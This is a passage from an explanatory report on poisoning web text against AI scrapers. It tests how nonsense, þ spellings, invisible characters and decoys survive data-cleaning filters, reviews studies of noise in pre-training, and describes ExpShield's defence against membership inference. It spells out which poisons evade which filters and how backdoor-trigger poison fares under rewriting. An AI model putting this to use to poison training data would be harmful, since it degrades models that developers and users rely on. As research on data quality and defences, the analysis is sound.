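The result also depends on the extractor. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which describes an open training dataset, compared the output of two extractors, Resiliparse and Trafilatura, with Common Crawl's own plain-text files on about 900,000 pages. Resiliparse kept about 10% more text than Trafilatura. Common Crawl's files were at least twice as long as the output of either extractor, mostly because they included menus and notices. A developer who starts from those files probably also keeps more hidden text.

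The other four kinds of page should get through extraction unchanged. Extractors remove parts of a page, such as menus and footers, and don't normally check for odd characters inside words. Markov nonsense and fluent decoys appear in ordinary paragraphs, so extractors probably won't remove them.

### Unicode normalisation

Unicode often has several ways to write the same character, and normalisation converts them to one. The stronger standard form, NFKC, also turns variants such as full-width letters into ordinary ones. But it doesn't change þ, because þ is a separate letter, and it doesn't turn a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin "a" or delete zero-width spaces. Normalisation therefore doesn't change the wording of any of the five kinds of page.

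Deleting invisible characters takes a separate rule, and the cleaning steps listed in *Olmo 3* don't include one. Developers do repair faults they expect. For *The German Commons* (2025), a collection of openly licensed German text, they corrected formatting errors left by OCR, which are common in its scanned sources. Other developers discard damaged documents. *PLLuM* (2025), the report on a family of Polish models, gives an acceptance rate of 0% for documents with encoding failures, illegible symbols or distorted spacing, although its pipeline allows leftover HTML tags. A page full of invisible characters might count as damaged by that standard, but a page with only a few probably wouldn't.

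### Running nonsense through the filter rules

Many developers clean their data with rules written for Gopher, an early DeepMind model. One rule requires a page to contain at least two stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of". According to *FineWeb2*, a lack of stop words can be a sign of gibberish. NVIDIA's data-cleaning software includes a stricter extractor, described in *stages.text.download.html_extractors.resiliparse*, which by default requires 32% of the words to be stop words.

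Here is a paragraph of the kind a Markov chain might produce:

> The keeper of the garden went to the harbour with a letter and the sea. Nobody had asked for the bread to be a window. She said that the morning was in the house of his brother. They have to walk with the river and forget that it rained. After the bell, the road was full of apples and the end of winter.

The table shows test results for this paragraph, a version with þ in place of every "th", and a version with a zero-width space inside every word of two or more letters. The first four rules are Gopher's and the last is NVIDIA's, applied with a standard English stop-word list.

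| Rule | Nonsense | Nonsense with þ | Nonsense with zero-width spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100,000 words | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Average word length of 3 to 10 characters | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| At least 80% of words contain a letter | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| At least two of "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with" | 8 | 5 | **0** |
| At least 32% stop words | 62% | 37% | **3%** |

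The plain nonsense passes every rule easily. A Markov chain reproduces the word frequencies of its source, so its output has about as many stop words as normal English. Pickering's script should produce similar results because it doesn't change words like "the".

The version with þ also passes, although "þe", "þat" and "wiþ" no longer count as stop words. It comes fairly close to failing NVIDIA's test, and a paragraph that started with fewer stop words could drop below 32%. Ordinary typos would have less effect. Misspelling six of the 63 words could remove at most four of Gopher's eight stop words from the paragraph.

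The version with zero-width spaces fails because a program searching for "the" doesn't find it when another character is in the middle. The paragraph would pass if the program deleted the invisible characters first. Liu and colleagues place their characters only inside words that are hard for a model to predict, which leaves most stop words intact, so a page protected this way should pass.

Fluent decoys pass rules like these as easily as human writing does. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) sampled 50 million Common Crawl pages from 2020 to 2026. Of the pages with at least 200 tokens of English, 85% passed a set of rules much like Gopher's. Using only the pages that passed, the study then looked for websites consisting mostly of machine-written prose. These made up 20.9% of the sites archived between January and July 2026, up from 2.0% in late 2022. Many machine-written pages therefore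 survive such rules, though these figures don't give the share that do.

Language detection probably won't remove much either. The Olmo 3 pipeline keeps a page if a small classifier gives it at least a 0.65 probability of being in English. Nonsense made of English words should pass. Frequent use of þ might lower the score because the letter is common in Icelandic, but most of the remaining text would still be English.

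The Olmo 3 developers also discard a page if it has fewer than five sentences, or if at least a fifth of its sentences look suspicious, for instance because they have too many capitals. The nonsense paragraph has exactly five normal-looking sentences, so it would pass both tests. The length rules remove 40% of the original web documents, the symbol rules 22% and the repetition rules 13%. The length rules are therefore likely to remove a very short decoy, whatever it contains. Text generated by a Markov chain built from a small source might also be repetitive enough to break the repetition rules.

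Newer pipelines measure more features of each page, but many of these are still simple counts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the share of stop words in several languages, the share of words without letters and the unigram entropy, a measure of how varied a page's vocabulary is:

$$H = -\sum_{w} p(w)\ln p(w)$$

Here $p(w)$ is the fraction of the page's words that are $w$. Replacing every "the" with "þe" leaves $H$ unchanged, because the new spelling appears exactly as often as the old one did. A Markov chain also roughly preserves $H$, at least on a long page.

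### Perplexity and quality classifiers

*FLUX* (2026), which describes a pipeline for preparing web text, says that simple rules can't effectively remove pages with weak content and that doing so usually takes a model. The model can be used to discard text with high perplexity, meaning text it predicts poorly. This should work fairly well on Markov nonsense, because a language model uses enough context to assign a low probability to "asked for the bread to be a window". It should not remove fluent decoys, which are easy to predict.

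Liu and colleagues tested whether perplexity could reveal their hidden additions. When the added tokens equaled a tenth of the text's length, neither perplexity nor embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's content, clearly separated protected texts from normal ones. They expect a filter to discard the whole text only when there are many more additions.

The Olmo 3 pipeline has no perplexity filter. It ranks pages with fastText, a small, fast classifier that relies on a text's words and short phrases, not on how its sentences fit together. This is a weakness against Markov nonsense, which copies its short phrases from real writing. The source text probably matters. Nagy's mixture of novels and a film script would look like fiction, while nonsense generated from a textbook might look like an explanation and score higher.

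Fluent decoys may even have an advantage, because the developers trained the classifier to prefer text resembling four sets of good examples over ordinary web pages. Three of the sets consist largely of answers from AI chatbots, and the fourth comes from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. A decoy written by a chatbot as an explanation is similar to these examples.

A good classifier score can also exempt a page from other filters. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) cites Nemotron-CC, a collection whose developers kept more data, without making the resulting models worse, by no longer applying the traditional rules to pages their classifiers had already selected. An essay with invisible characters in every word might fail a stop-word rule but survive in a pipeline like this, if the characters didn't also lower its classifier score too much.

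### Removing duplicates

Deduplication affects an altered page mainly if a clean copy already exists. To find near-copies, the Olmo 3 pipeline breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five tokens. It aims to catch pairs of documents where at least 80% of the distinct sequences across the two appear in both.

Changing one token affects five of these sequences. If an author changes 10 widely spaced tokens in a 1,000-token essay, the two versions still overlap by about 90%, so the altered version would probably replace the clean one. Writing þ for "th" might change 80 words in an essay of that length, which would lower the overlap to roughly 40%, so the clean version would stay in the dataset too. For an essay that has been online for years, a few well-chosen changes might therefore work better than a consistent new spelling.

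The pipeline also removes repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, keeping at least one copy. If an owner adds the same long block of hidden text to every post, this step could remove nearly all the copies and leave the posts clean, but a block under 500 bytes might survive.

Deduplication is unlikely to remove much of the output of nonsense generators and Poison Fountain, because they keep producing new text. Decoys written in advance are more vulnerable. If a company serves the same page on thousands of websites, only one copy might remain in the training data.

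### When a model rewrites the page

Some developors have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose and train on the result. Graf and colleagues tested how well four kinds of poison survive this rewriting. They took poisoned pages that had already passed the quality filters and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase them one paragraph at a time in the style of Wikipedia.

| Poison | What had to survive | Share that survived |
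|---|---|---|
| Praise of one company or product over its rival | The claim | 65.3% |
| Unsafe answers to harmful questions | The trigger phrase | 6.7% |
| Random characters after a trigger | The trigger and the random characters | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word | The repetition | 1.0% |

Rewriting usually removed the trigger phrase, but the content of the unsafe answers survived in 70% of cases. Rewriting therefore works well against strange text but much less well against false claims in normal prose.

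Capable models can read þ and scattered typos, so a rewriting model would probably correct the spelling and keep the meaning. It would probably also drop a few invisible characters. Poison Fountain's made-up facts would be more likely to survive, unless the rewriting model corrected them.

### What developers say about detecting poison

Commercial laboratories may have methods for detecting poison that outsiders don't know about, but open developers disclose more about their filtering. Four of the five people who wrote HALFLIFE also worked on the open model Olmo 3, and they write that current filters are "not specifically designed to detect adversarial injections". The filters also judge whole documents, so a poisoned comment can pass if it appears below a good article.

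Guo, Peng and colleagues, some of whom work at Shanghai AI Laboratory, argue in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) that cleaning reduces noise in pre-training data but can't eliminate it. Strict filters, they say, also remove rare and useful documents, and checking everything thoroughly costs too much.

A free detector can miss kinds of machine-written pages that a commercial one catches. He and Govindan mainly used Binoculars, a free detector, which worked well on older text. But when they made seven websites with each of several newer models, Binoculars missed every site written by GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5. In another test, Pangram, a commercial detector, correctly classified all 1,320 pages. Half of those pages came from a website builder whose new sites Binoculars had missed completely.

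They estimate that checking 15 pages from each of 100,000 websites costs about $300 with Binoculars and more than $100,000 with Pangram. At those rates, checking the 9.7 billion web documents left after Olmo 3's deduplication would cost about $2 million with Binoculars and $650 million with Pangram. The Olmo 3 developers spent about $11,300 on all the filtering before deduplication. A developer could save money by checking only the best pages, but neither detector can distinguish a poisoned page from a harmless one that a chatbot wrote.

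Graf and colleagues suggest less demanding defences against poisoned comments. Developers could remove comment sections during extraction, trust pages less if anyone can post on them, or compare snapshots of a page from different crawls and look for suspicious additions. Comparing snapshots could also reveal that a site owner had altered an old essay, and developers could then use the earlier version.

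## Does noise in the training data make models learn less?

Some nonsense survives data cleaning, and models train on it. Experiments suggest that random noise usually makes a model slightly worse, about as much as collecting less real text would. Some kinds of noise can make training fail completely, but a known change to the model's design prevented this in tests.

Most of this evidence comes from small models trained on data containing random tokens, not the text that poisoning tools produce. One student project tested such a tool, but the results were inconclusive.

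### Random tokens in GPT-2

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained several 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on about 8 billion tokens of web text. They added random tokens to the end of the dataset until these made up 1%, 5% or 20% of it. They measured each model's loss on clean text it hadn't seen.

The loss was 0.2% higher with 5% noise than without noise, and about 1% higher with 20% noise. Noise also had little effect on a larger model with 774 million parameters, whose loss was 2.83 with 5% noise and 2.82 without.

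The researchers also tested whether the small models' internal representations were still useful for sorting reviews and forum posts into categories. A simple classifier using these representations averaged 71.2% accuracy without noise and 71.3% with 20% noise.

Noise drawn mostly from one small part of the vocabulary lowered that accuracy to 69.8%, even though it raised the loss less than evenly spread noise did. The drop disappeared when the researchers used a slightly more complex classifier, so this is weak evidence of harm, but it does show that the loss doesn't always reflect the effects of noise.

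Two other teams used more noise. Guo and colleagues replaced whole training sequences with random tokens. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, left the input text intact but randomly changed the next token the model was trained to predict.

| Study | Parameters | Share of noise | Increase in loss on clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ru and colleagues | 124 million | 5% | 0.2% |
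| Ru and colleagues | 124 million | 20% | about 1% |
| Ru and colleagues | 774 million | 5% | 0.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | 160 million | 10% | 0.9% |
| Guo and colleagues | 160 million | 30% | 2.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | 160 million | 50% | 5.3% |
| Peng and Jin | 124 million | 50% | 25% |

### Why 5% noise does less than 5% damage

A model can usually tell random tokens from real text by looking at the tokens that came before. If these are gibberish, the next one probably will be too. Ru and colleagues show that the loss on the whole training set is then a weighted average:

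$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \alpha L_{\text{noise}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{clean}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of noise. GPT-2 chooses from about 50,000 tokens, so its loss on tokens drawn uniformly at random can't fall much below ln 50,000, or about 10.8. Once the model gives every token about the same probability after gibberish, it has almost nothing more to learn from the noise and can lower its average loss further only by getting better at real text.

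If a model has a loss of 2.9 on real text and 10.8 on noise, its average training loss on data with 5% noise is 0.05 × 10.8 + 0.95 × 2.9, or about 3.3. That is 14% higher than its loss on real text alone, even though the model predicts real text as well as before.

Peng and Jin found a much larger increase because their models couldn't predict when noise would appear. Half the time, a random token followed normal text. The best a model can do then is halve the probability it gives to every sensible next token, which doubles its perplexity. The measured perplexity rose from 17.6 to 36.2, just over double. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from the model correctly giving half its probability to random tokens, and it had still learned which real words were likely.

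### Noise takes the place of real text

Noise also uses up training time that the model could have spent on real text, and Guo and colleagues' results suggest that this accounts for most of the damage. Their small model reached a loss of 3.627 when trained on clean text for 10,000 steps, and 3.506 when trained for 20,000. When half the sequences were noise, 20,000 steps included as much real text as 10,000 clean steps, and the loss was 3.656. About four fifths of the gap between the two 20,000-step models therefore came from missing text, and the rest came from the noise itself.

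Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, measured this trade-off more systematically. They trained small language models on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens and damaged up to half of the documents. In each damaged document, they replaced half the tokens with random ones. Their results from 63 training runs fit this formula:

$$L = E + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}Q^{\gamma}}$$

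$D$ is the number of tokens and $Q$ is the share of undamaged documents. $B$ and $E$ are constants for a model of a given size. The exponents $\beta$ and $\gamma$ determine how strongly the loss depends on the amount of text and on its quality.

The researchers conclude that models tolerate moderate damage better than simple theories predict. But their estimates of the two exponents are almost equal, at 0.396 and 0.401, so damaging 10% of the documents has about the same effect as deleting them, even though half of the tokens in the damaged documents are intact.

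Losing a fixed share of the text matters less when the dataset is large. According to the fitted formula, damaging half the documents raises the loss by about 0.31 with 100 million tokens but only 0.05 with 10 billion. Repeating the data can also make up for lost text. Ru and colleagues trained long enough to go through their clean dataset about 25 times, or about 20 times with 20% noise. Noise would probably do more harm to a model trained on most pages only once.

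### When noise makes training fail

Noise can make training fail, not just raise the loss slightly. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters and found that in some runs the loss jumped and stayed high instead of continuing to fall.

The researchers put random tokens inside real documents and repeated each experiment 20 times with different random starting points. They counted a run as a failure if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous best for at least 600 steps. None of the runs on clean data failed.

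The kind of noise mattered a great deal. Noise drawn from only five tokens caused more failures than noise drawn from the whole vocabulary of 200,000. The choice of those five tokens made almost no difference, even between very common tokens and ones that never appeared in the clean data. Inserting extra tokens also caused more failures than replacing existing ones.

The researchers then tested models of different shapes with the most harmful kind of noise. Adding layers, which process the text one after another, made failures much more common, while making each layer wider had little effect. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters failed in three of 20 runs (15%) when only 5% of the tokens were noise. With so few runs, the true rate could be considerably higher or lower. The runs were also short, at about 5 billion tokens each, and would have missed any failures later in training.

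These failures seem to involve attention, the part of the model that scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. In the runs that failed, some scores became extremely large. A technique called QK-layernorm limits these scores by rescaling the numbers used to calculate them. It prevented every failure in a model with 540 million parameters, even at 70% noise, where all 20 runs had failed without it.

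A developer would also notice a failed run, because the loss is the main thing people watch during training. Zhang and colleagues found a way to tell from the size of the attention scores whether noisy data or a badly chosen training setting caused the failure. The developer could then clean the data and restart from a saved copy of the model. Noise that makes training fail could therefore waste a company's time and money, but it is unlikely to lead the company to release a broken model.

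### Why the two studies found different things

Zhang and colleagues criticise Ru and colleagues for testing too narrow a range of noise. The two sets of results are nevertheless compatible, because the experiments differed in several ways:

- Ru and colleagues mostly used tokens from the whole vocabulary, which was the least harmful choice in the later study.
- They kept the noise separate from the real text, while Zhang and colleagues scattered it through real documents. A model can't easily ignore noise that might appear after any word.
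- They trained one small model at each noise level. Even if a model has a 15% chance of failing, a single run will succeed 85% of the time.

Ru and colleagues' larger model trained normally with 5% noise. It had 774 million parameters, and the standard GPT-2 of that size has 36 layers. Depth therefore probably mattered less than the kind of noise and its position, although one successful run isn't enough to be sure.

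Peng and Jin found that noise drawn from the whole vocabulary can also disrupt training if there is enough of it. Their GPT-2 models didn't train properly at the usual settings when a third or half of the target tokens were random. Averaging over more text before each update to the model fixed this, because the random errors largely cancelled out. Each update needed twice as much text when a third of the target tokens were random, and 12 times as much when half were.

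### Would noise made of five tokens pass a filter?

Zhang and colleagues recommend cleaning the data as the best solution, but they didn't test whether a filter would catch their noise. Whether it would probably depends on how densely the noise fills each page.

At 5% noise, a 1,000-token essay would contain about 53 extra tokens, or roughly ten copies of each of the five. If these were common words, a sentence might read "The museum opens at nine of on weekdays and closes at five." Simple rules about length, symbols and stop words would almost certainly let this through. A perplexity filter might also miss it, since one stray word in 20 raises a page's average loss only a little if the same five words repeat.

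But noise at this density would make up 5% of a whole training set only if it were on practically every page the developer collected. If only a tenth of the pages took part, half of each page would have to be noise, and if only a twentieth did, those pages would have to be entirely noise.

A page made of only five different words is very easy to detect. Its unigram entropy, which some pipelines calculate to measure how varied the vocabulary is, can't be higher than ln 5, or about 1.6. A page that used 100 different words equally often would score 4.6. Rules against repetition should also catch the five-word page.

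A perplexity filter on its own might rate a page with only five different words as unusually good. Guo and colleagues sorted web pages by a language model's average loss on each one, and treated the third with the highest loss as noisy. On the five-word page, a model could soon assign each word a one-in-five chance of coming next. Its loss would then approach 1.6, which is lower than on most normal prose. A developer would therefore need to check for repetition as well.

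The most harmful noise in these experiments is therefore hard to detect when spread thinly, but it becomes easy to detect if a few sites supply all of it. Zhang and colleagues put noise in every document, so it is unclear whether the same amount would cause failures if it were concentrated in a few pages.

### Making models more resistant to noise

Developers can also prepare a model to cope with noise. Guo and colleagues did this with a short warm-up before normal pre-training, using sequences generated by 1,000 untrained recurrent neural networks (an older type of network) with random settings. The sequences look like gibberish, but each token depends on the ones before it, so the model has patterns to learn.

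For a model with 1 billion parameters, the warm-up used only 65 million tokens. With 15% noise in the main training data, the model then needed 49% less text to reach the same loss as a model without the warm-up. The researchers also tested how well these models predicted the last word of a passage when that word depended on the whole passage. The table shows their perplexity on this test, where lower is better.

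| Noise in training data | Without warm-up | With warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 113.7 | 76.5 |
| 5% | 130.0 | 83.1 |
| 10% | 141.8 | 86.6 |
| 15% | 159.7 | 94.2 |

Without the warm-up, 5% noise raised perplexity by 14%. This is the best evidence in these studies that a small share of random noise can noticeably weaken a model. The underlying loss rose by about 3%, so the perplexity figure somewhat overstates the difference. The models were also trained on only about 1.6 billion tokens, very few for their size. On a multiple-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, 5% noise barely changed accuracy, from 62.7% to 62.6%.

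A model given the warm-up and then trained on data with 15% noise did better on the last-word test than a model trained on clean text without the warm-up.

The researchers looked at the models' attention to find out why. Models without the warm-up increasingly used random tokens to predict other random tokens, which doesn't help. Models with the warm-up did this even more at first, but soon did it less.

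The warm-up may help commercial models less, since they train for much longer. In the 160-million-parameter model with 50% noise, it lowered the loss by 0.057 after 10,000 steps but only 0.031 after 20,000. Still, poisoners can't assume that damage measured in an ordinary model will also occur in one whose developers have prepared for noise.

### Why writing þ is different from adding noise

Replacing every "th" with þ removes almost no information from the text because the replacement follows a fixed rule. If "e" follows "th" half the time, it will also follow þ half the time. A model can learn this pattern just as it learned the original, whereas a random token gives it no pattern to learn.

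Ru and colleagues make a similar point about languages. A French page might look like noise to a model trained only on English, but it follows its own patterns. The researchers calculate that a model could learn both languages with little harm to either, and suggest that this helps explain why multilingual models work. They didn't train a bilingual model to test the calculation.

Linguists have tested whether models can learn systematically altered languages. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) took Wikipedia text in nine languages, including English, Finnish and Hebrew, and changed each language by fixed rules that no known human language follows. One rule swapped each pair of neighbouring words, another reversed every sentence, and a third rearranged all sentences of the same length in the same way. They trained a separate GPT-2 model on each version.

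GPT-2 usually learned the altered language about as easily as the original, and sometimes more easily. Ease of learning varied much more between real languages, such as Finnish and Italian, than between a language and its altered versions.

Not all researchers agree. Ziv and colleagues were responding to a 2024 study by Kallini and colleagues, which used only English and found that GPT-2 learned the normal text more easily than altered versions. But a small difference in difficulty is far from enough for a site owner who hopes þ will stop a model from learning.

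These studies changed the order of words, not their spelling, so they support the case about þ only by analogy. Text with þ should be easier to learn than reversed sentences, because the grammar and most of the letters stay the same. A model trained on billions of normal pages also has only one new spelling rule to learn.

Irregular misspellings fall between þ and random tokens. If a writer spells "because" differently each time, a model can't learn one simple rule for the word, but it can still learn a lot from the context and the remaining letters.

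### A student test of real anti-scraping tools

Blake Theis and Kiran Wijesooriya, students at Ohio State University, tested anti-scraping poison in *Autopoison*, a course project from spring 2025. They used Spigot, which generates nonsense with Markov chains much as Nepenthes and iocaine do, and a program that writes conspiracy theories about subjects mentioned in a text.

The students fine-tuned an existing model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 10,000 documents rather than pre-training one from scratch, which would have been far more expensive. They replaced 20 of every 100 characters in each poisoned document with Markov nonsense. The table shows the model's loss on clean text after 4, 10 or 40 passes through the documents. A dash means the students reported no result.

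| Share of documents with Markov nonsense | 4 times | 10 times | 40 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.341 | 2.427 | 2.580 |
| 2% | 2.341 | – | 2.576 |
| 5% | – | 2.426 | 2.575 |
| 20% | 2.348 | – | 2.566 |
| 50% | 2.365 | 2.435 | 2.563 |

After four passes through the documents, models trained on more nonsense had a slightly higher loss, up 1% when half the documents were poisoned. After 40 passes, more nonsense meant a lower loss. Training for too long on the same documents did far more harm than the nonsense, raising the loss from 2.341 to 2.580 without any poison.

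The conspiracy theories had no clear effect either. Of the four amounts the students tried, from 0.5% to 3%, the smallest raised the loss most, which suggests that the differences were mostly due to chance.

Theis and Wijesooriya conclude that they can't say whether either method works. They also report perplexities above 100,000, which don't match their reported losses, because a loss of 2.427 corresponds to a perplexity of about 11.

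The project is useful mainly because it used the output of a real tool. It provides little evidence about pre-training because the students started with an already trained model and adjusted less than 0.3% of its parameters.

### Could fluent errors do more harm?

The effects of random tokens may not predict those of Poison Fountain, whose text reads normally but contains mistakes. A model can distinguish a block of gibberish from normal text and process it separately, but a well-written page may contain nothing that marks it as wrong. Errors that follow a pattern are also less likely than random ones to cancel out.

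Peng and Jin tested something slightly closer to this. They trained models to translate or summarise, but replaced half of the correct answers with the output of a poorly trained model. The loss rose by 31.5% for translation and 17.9% for summarisation. They didn't try random errors on the same tasks, so these figures don't show that the more realistic errors were worse. In a separate test with image classifiers, systematic mistakes did more harm than random ones.

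Guo and colleagues also cite research in which low-quality data reduced the amount of knowledge a model could store, in some cases to a twentieth. That effect is far larger than any that random tokens had on models that finished training. Low-quality text can contain details that a model memorises, and these might take up room it would otherwise use for better information. This research therefore supports using fluent decoys more than it supports using gibberish, though nobody has shown that decoy pages reduce what a model can store at the rates they might reach in a real training set.

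### How many websites would it take?

Zhang and colleagues planned some of their training settings around 15 trillion tokens, the amount used for Meta's Llama 3. Five percent of that is 750 billion tokens. If each participating website contributed a million tokens that survived cleaning, it would take 750,000 websites to reach that total.

But a nonsense generator can serve far more than a million tokens. OpenAI's GPTBot made 150.7 million requests to Silvers's fake website in five months. If each one returned a new 1,000-token page, that would be about 151 billion tokens, or 1% of the dataset. Five such sites could supply the full 5% if OpenAI kept every page.

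The site's text almost certainly wouldn't all reach the final training mix, since only about one in eighty of the web documents that Olmo 3's developers started with did. At that rate, the site would contribute about 1.9 billion tokens, or 0.013% of the dataset, and reaching 5% would take about 400 such sites. Even this estimate assumes that pages of nonsense are kept as often as ordinary pages. A developer could also count the pages from each site and investigate any unfamiliar site that supplied millions.

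If poisoners reached 5% of the training text, the studies of random noise suggest the effect would be similar to losing that text. A developer could make up for this by training on about 5% more tokens, if more good text was available. That would be a real expense for a large company but wouldn't stop the model from learning. Planting one particular behaviour in a model can take far fewer pages than that.

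## Can authors keep a model from learning their own text?

Making a whole model worse would take an enormous number of pages, but many authors only want to keep a model from learning their own text.

Experiments suggest that adding invisible characters to a text can keep a model from learning it, as long as nobody deletes the characters before training. A newer method rewrites text in fluent English so that models trained on it perform badly, but its developers tested it only on questions paired with answers. All of these experiments involved fine-tuning existing models on small collections of text, which is very different from pre-training on the web.

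### How to tell whether a model has trained on a text

Researchers often check for memorisation with membership inference, a test that tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the text, which is how poorly the model predicts it. Models usually predict text they trained on better than similar text they didn't, so an unusually low loss suggests that the text was in the training data.

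The standard measure of such a test is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the probability that the test gives a stronger score to a randomly chosen text from the training data than to one from outside it. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

Suppose a model's loss is 2.1, 2.6 and 3.0 on three texts it trained on, and 2.8, 3.1 and 3.3 on three texts it didn't. Pairing each text from the first group with each text from the second gives nine pairs. The training text has the lower loss in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89.

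An author wants an AUC close to 0.5, because the test then can't distinguish their essay from one the model wasn't trained on. Even then, the model could have learned the essay's argument without becoming unusually good at predicting its wording.

### How ExpShield works

ExpShield, which inserts invisible characters into web text, relies on the idea that a model memorises a text mainly through the words that are hardest to predict. A predictable word changes the model very little during training, much less than a rare name does.

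To test this idea, Liu and colleagues took some training texts and deleted the 40% of tokens that were hardest to predict. The AUC for those texts fell to 0.56, compared with 0.68 when they deleted a random 40%.

ExpShield can't delete anything, because people still have to read the page. It disrupts the hard words in three steps:

1. It runs the text through a small open model, such as GPT-2, and records the probability of each token.
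2. It picks the tokens with the lowest probabilities.
3. It inserts randomly chosen invisible characters inside those words until it has used up a set budget.

A budget of 0.4 allows four added tokens for every ten original tokens, and a budget of 1 allows ten.

When an invisible character splits a word, a model that trains on the text learns to predict the fragments with that character between them. This does little to raise the probability of the intact word, which is a different token. The fragments also change the context for the words that follow. The author doesn't need to know which model will train on the page, because different models largely agree on which words are hard to predict.

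The researchers compared several ways of altering the text. The table shows the AUC for GPT-2 after fine-tuning on doctor-patient conversations, with a budget of 0.4. The hidden words are random words that the page's styling keeps off the screen.

| Alteration | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.888 |
| Hidden words at regular intervals | 0.771 |
| Hidden words at random places | 0.695 |
| Hidden words before the hardest words | 0.686 |
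| Invisible characters at random places | 0.639 |
| Invisible characters inside the hardest words | 0.594 |

Regular spacing worked worst, probably because a model can learn to ignore a regular pattern. Choosing the hardest words helped only a little. In this test, an author who put invisible characters in random places would have got most of the protection without using a language model.

### Results by model and budget

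In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues protected 10% of the training texts. They ran four versions of membership inference on the original wording of the protected texts and reported the most successful one. One version compares the model's loss with that of a second model trained on similar texts, to account for texts that any model would predict well.

| Model and texts | No protection | Budget 0.4 | Budget 1 |
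|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, patient conversations | 0.888 | 0.594 | 0.590 |
| GPT-2 with a privacy backdoor, patient conversations | 0.953 | 0.587 | 0.550 |
| OPT-350M, Enron emails | 0.997 | 0.892 | 0.684 |
| OPT-125M with a privacy backdoor, news articles | 0.998 | 0.890 | 0.621 |
| Llama 2-7B, patient conversations | 0.986 | 0.753 | 0.630 |
| BLIP-2, image captions | 1.000 | 0.551 | 0.519 |

The best-known result, a fall in AUC from 0.95 to 0.55, comes from the second row, where the attacker uses a privacy backdoor. Before fine-tuning begins, the attacker trains the model further on similar texts so that it will memorise more. ExpShield therefore did well under conditions that should have favoured the attacker.

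The smaller budget was much less reliable. The test still had an AUC of about 0.89 on the emails and the news articles, so it could identify most of the protected texts. The larger budget worked better on every model, but it can double the number of tokens on the page, which makes the alteration easier for a company to notice.

An average can hide a few texts that the model memorised well, so Liu and colleagues also scored each text separately. They call the score instance exploitation:

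$$\text{exploitation} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{without}}}{p_{\text{with}}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of comparable texts that a model predicts at least as well as the text being tested. The numerator comes from a model that didn't train on the text, and the denominator from one that did. If training moves a text from the best-predicted 10% to the best-predicted 1%, the score is ln 10, or 2.3. Every text protected with invisible characters scored below 0.5, and a score of 0.5 is equivalent to moving from the top 10% to about the top 6%.

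### How much did the model still learn?

The AUC shows whether a model treats a text differently from one it hasn't seen, but not how much the model improved on that text. To measure improvement, Liu and colleagues reported the model's loss. They protected 80% of a set of patient conversations and measured the loss on the original wording of the protected conversations and on texts that were in no training set.

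| Model | Loss on the 80% of texts | Loss on unseen texts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.219 | 4.181 |
| Trained with no protection | 3.586 | 3.646 |
| Trained with a budget of 0.4 | 3.916 | 3.846 |
| Trained with a budget of 1 | 4.023 | 3.896 |

Without protection, training lowered the loss on the 80% of texts by 0.633. With a budget of 1, it lowered the loss by 0.196, so 31% of the improvement remained. With a budget of 0.4, 48% remained.

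The other 20% of the conversations were unprotected, and a model that trains on some patient conversations gets better at predicting all of them. With a budget of 1, the model's loss fell by 0.285 on unseen texts, more than it fell on the protected ones. The drop on the protected texts therefore doesn't show that it learned about a third of what it could have learned from them.

A second experiment helps separate the two sources. The researchers removed the protected 80% of texts and trained the model on the rest. Its perplexity on unseen conversations was 46.9, equivalent to a loss of 3.849, so the unprotected texts alone had lowered that loss by 0.332. This could more than account for the 0.196 improvement on the protected texts, so the model may have learned nothing useful from them.

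### Protecting a text compared with removing it

If protection works perfectly, a model should perform as if the text had never been in its training data. Liu and colleagues tested this with different shares of the patient conversations. The table shows how much the model's perplexity on unseen texts rose compared with training on the full unprotected data.

| Share of texts | Texts removed | Texts protected |
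|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 3.78 | 4.31 |
| 80% | 8.62 | 10.91 |

At every level, the company would have had a better model without the protected texts. The difference is small when few authors take part, as is likely on the real web, but it gives a company some reason to discard pages like these.

When the researchers protected every text in the set, the model could end up worse than it was before training. Protecting 80% of the texts made the model memorise the unprotected ones more, because they had become unusual, but protecting 5% slightly reduced the risk to the other texts.

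All the measures above use the original wording, so they could miss memorisation of the altered text. A model might fail to memorise "language" as a whole word but still memorise the sequence of fragments and invisible characters that replaced it. Anyone who got the model to reproduce that sequence could delete the invisible characters and read the original text.

Models seem to remember such alterations. In a separate experiment with hidden words, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 the exact words they had added and could tell with near certainty that it had trained on them. They suggest using this test to prove that a company copied a page. They also recommend that companies remove invisible characters from users' prompts, partly so that nobody can prompt the model with the altered text.

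### Deleting the invisible characters

Like CAPE, ExpShield fails if a company deletes the invisible characters first, as Liu and colleagues concede.

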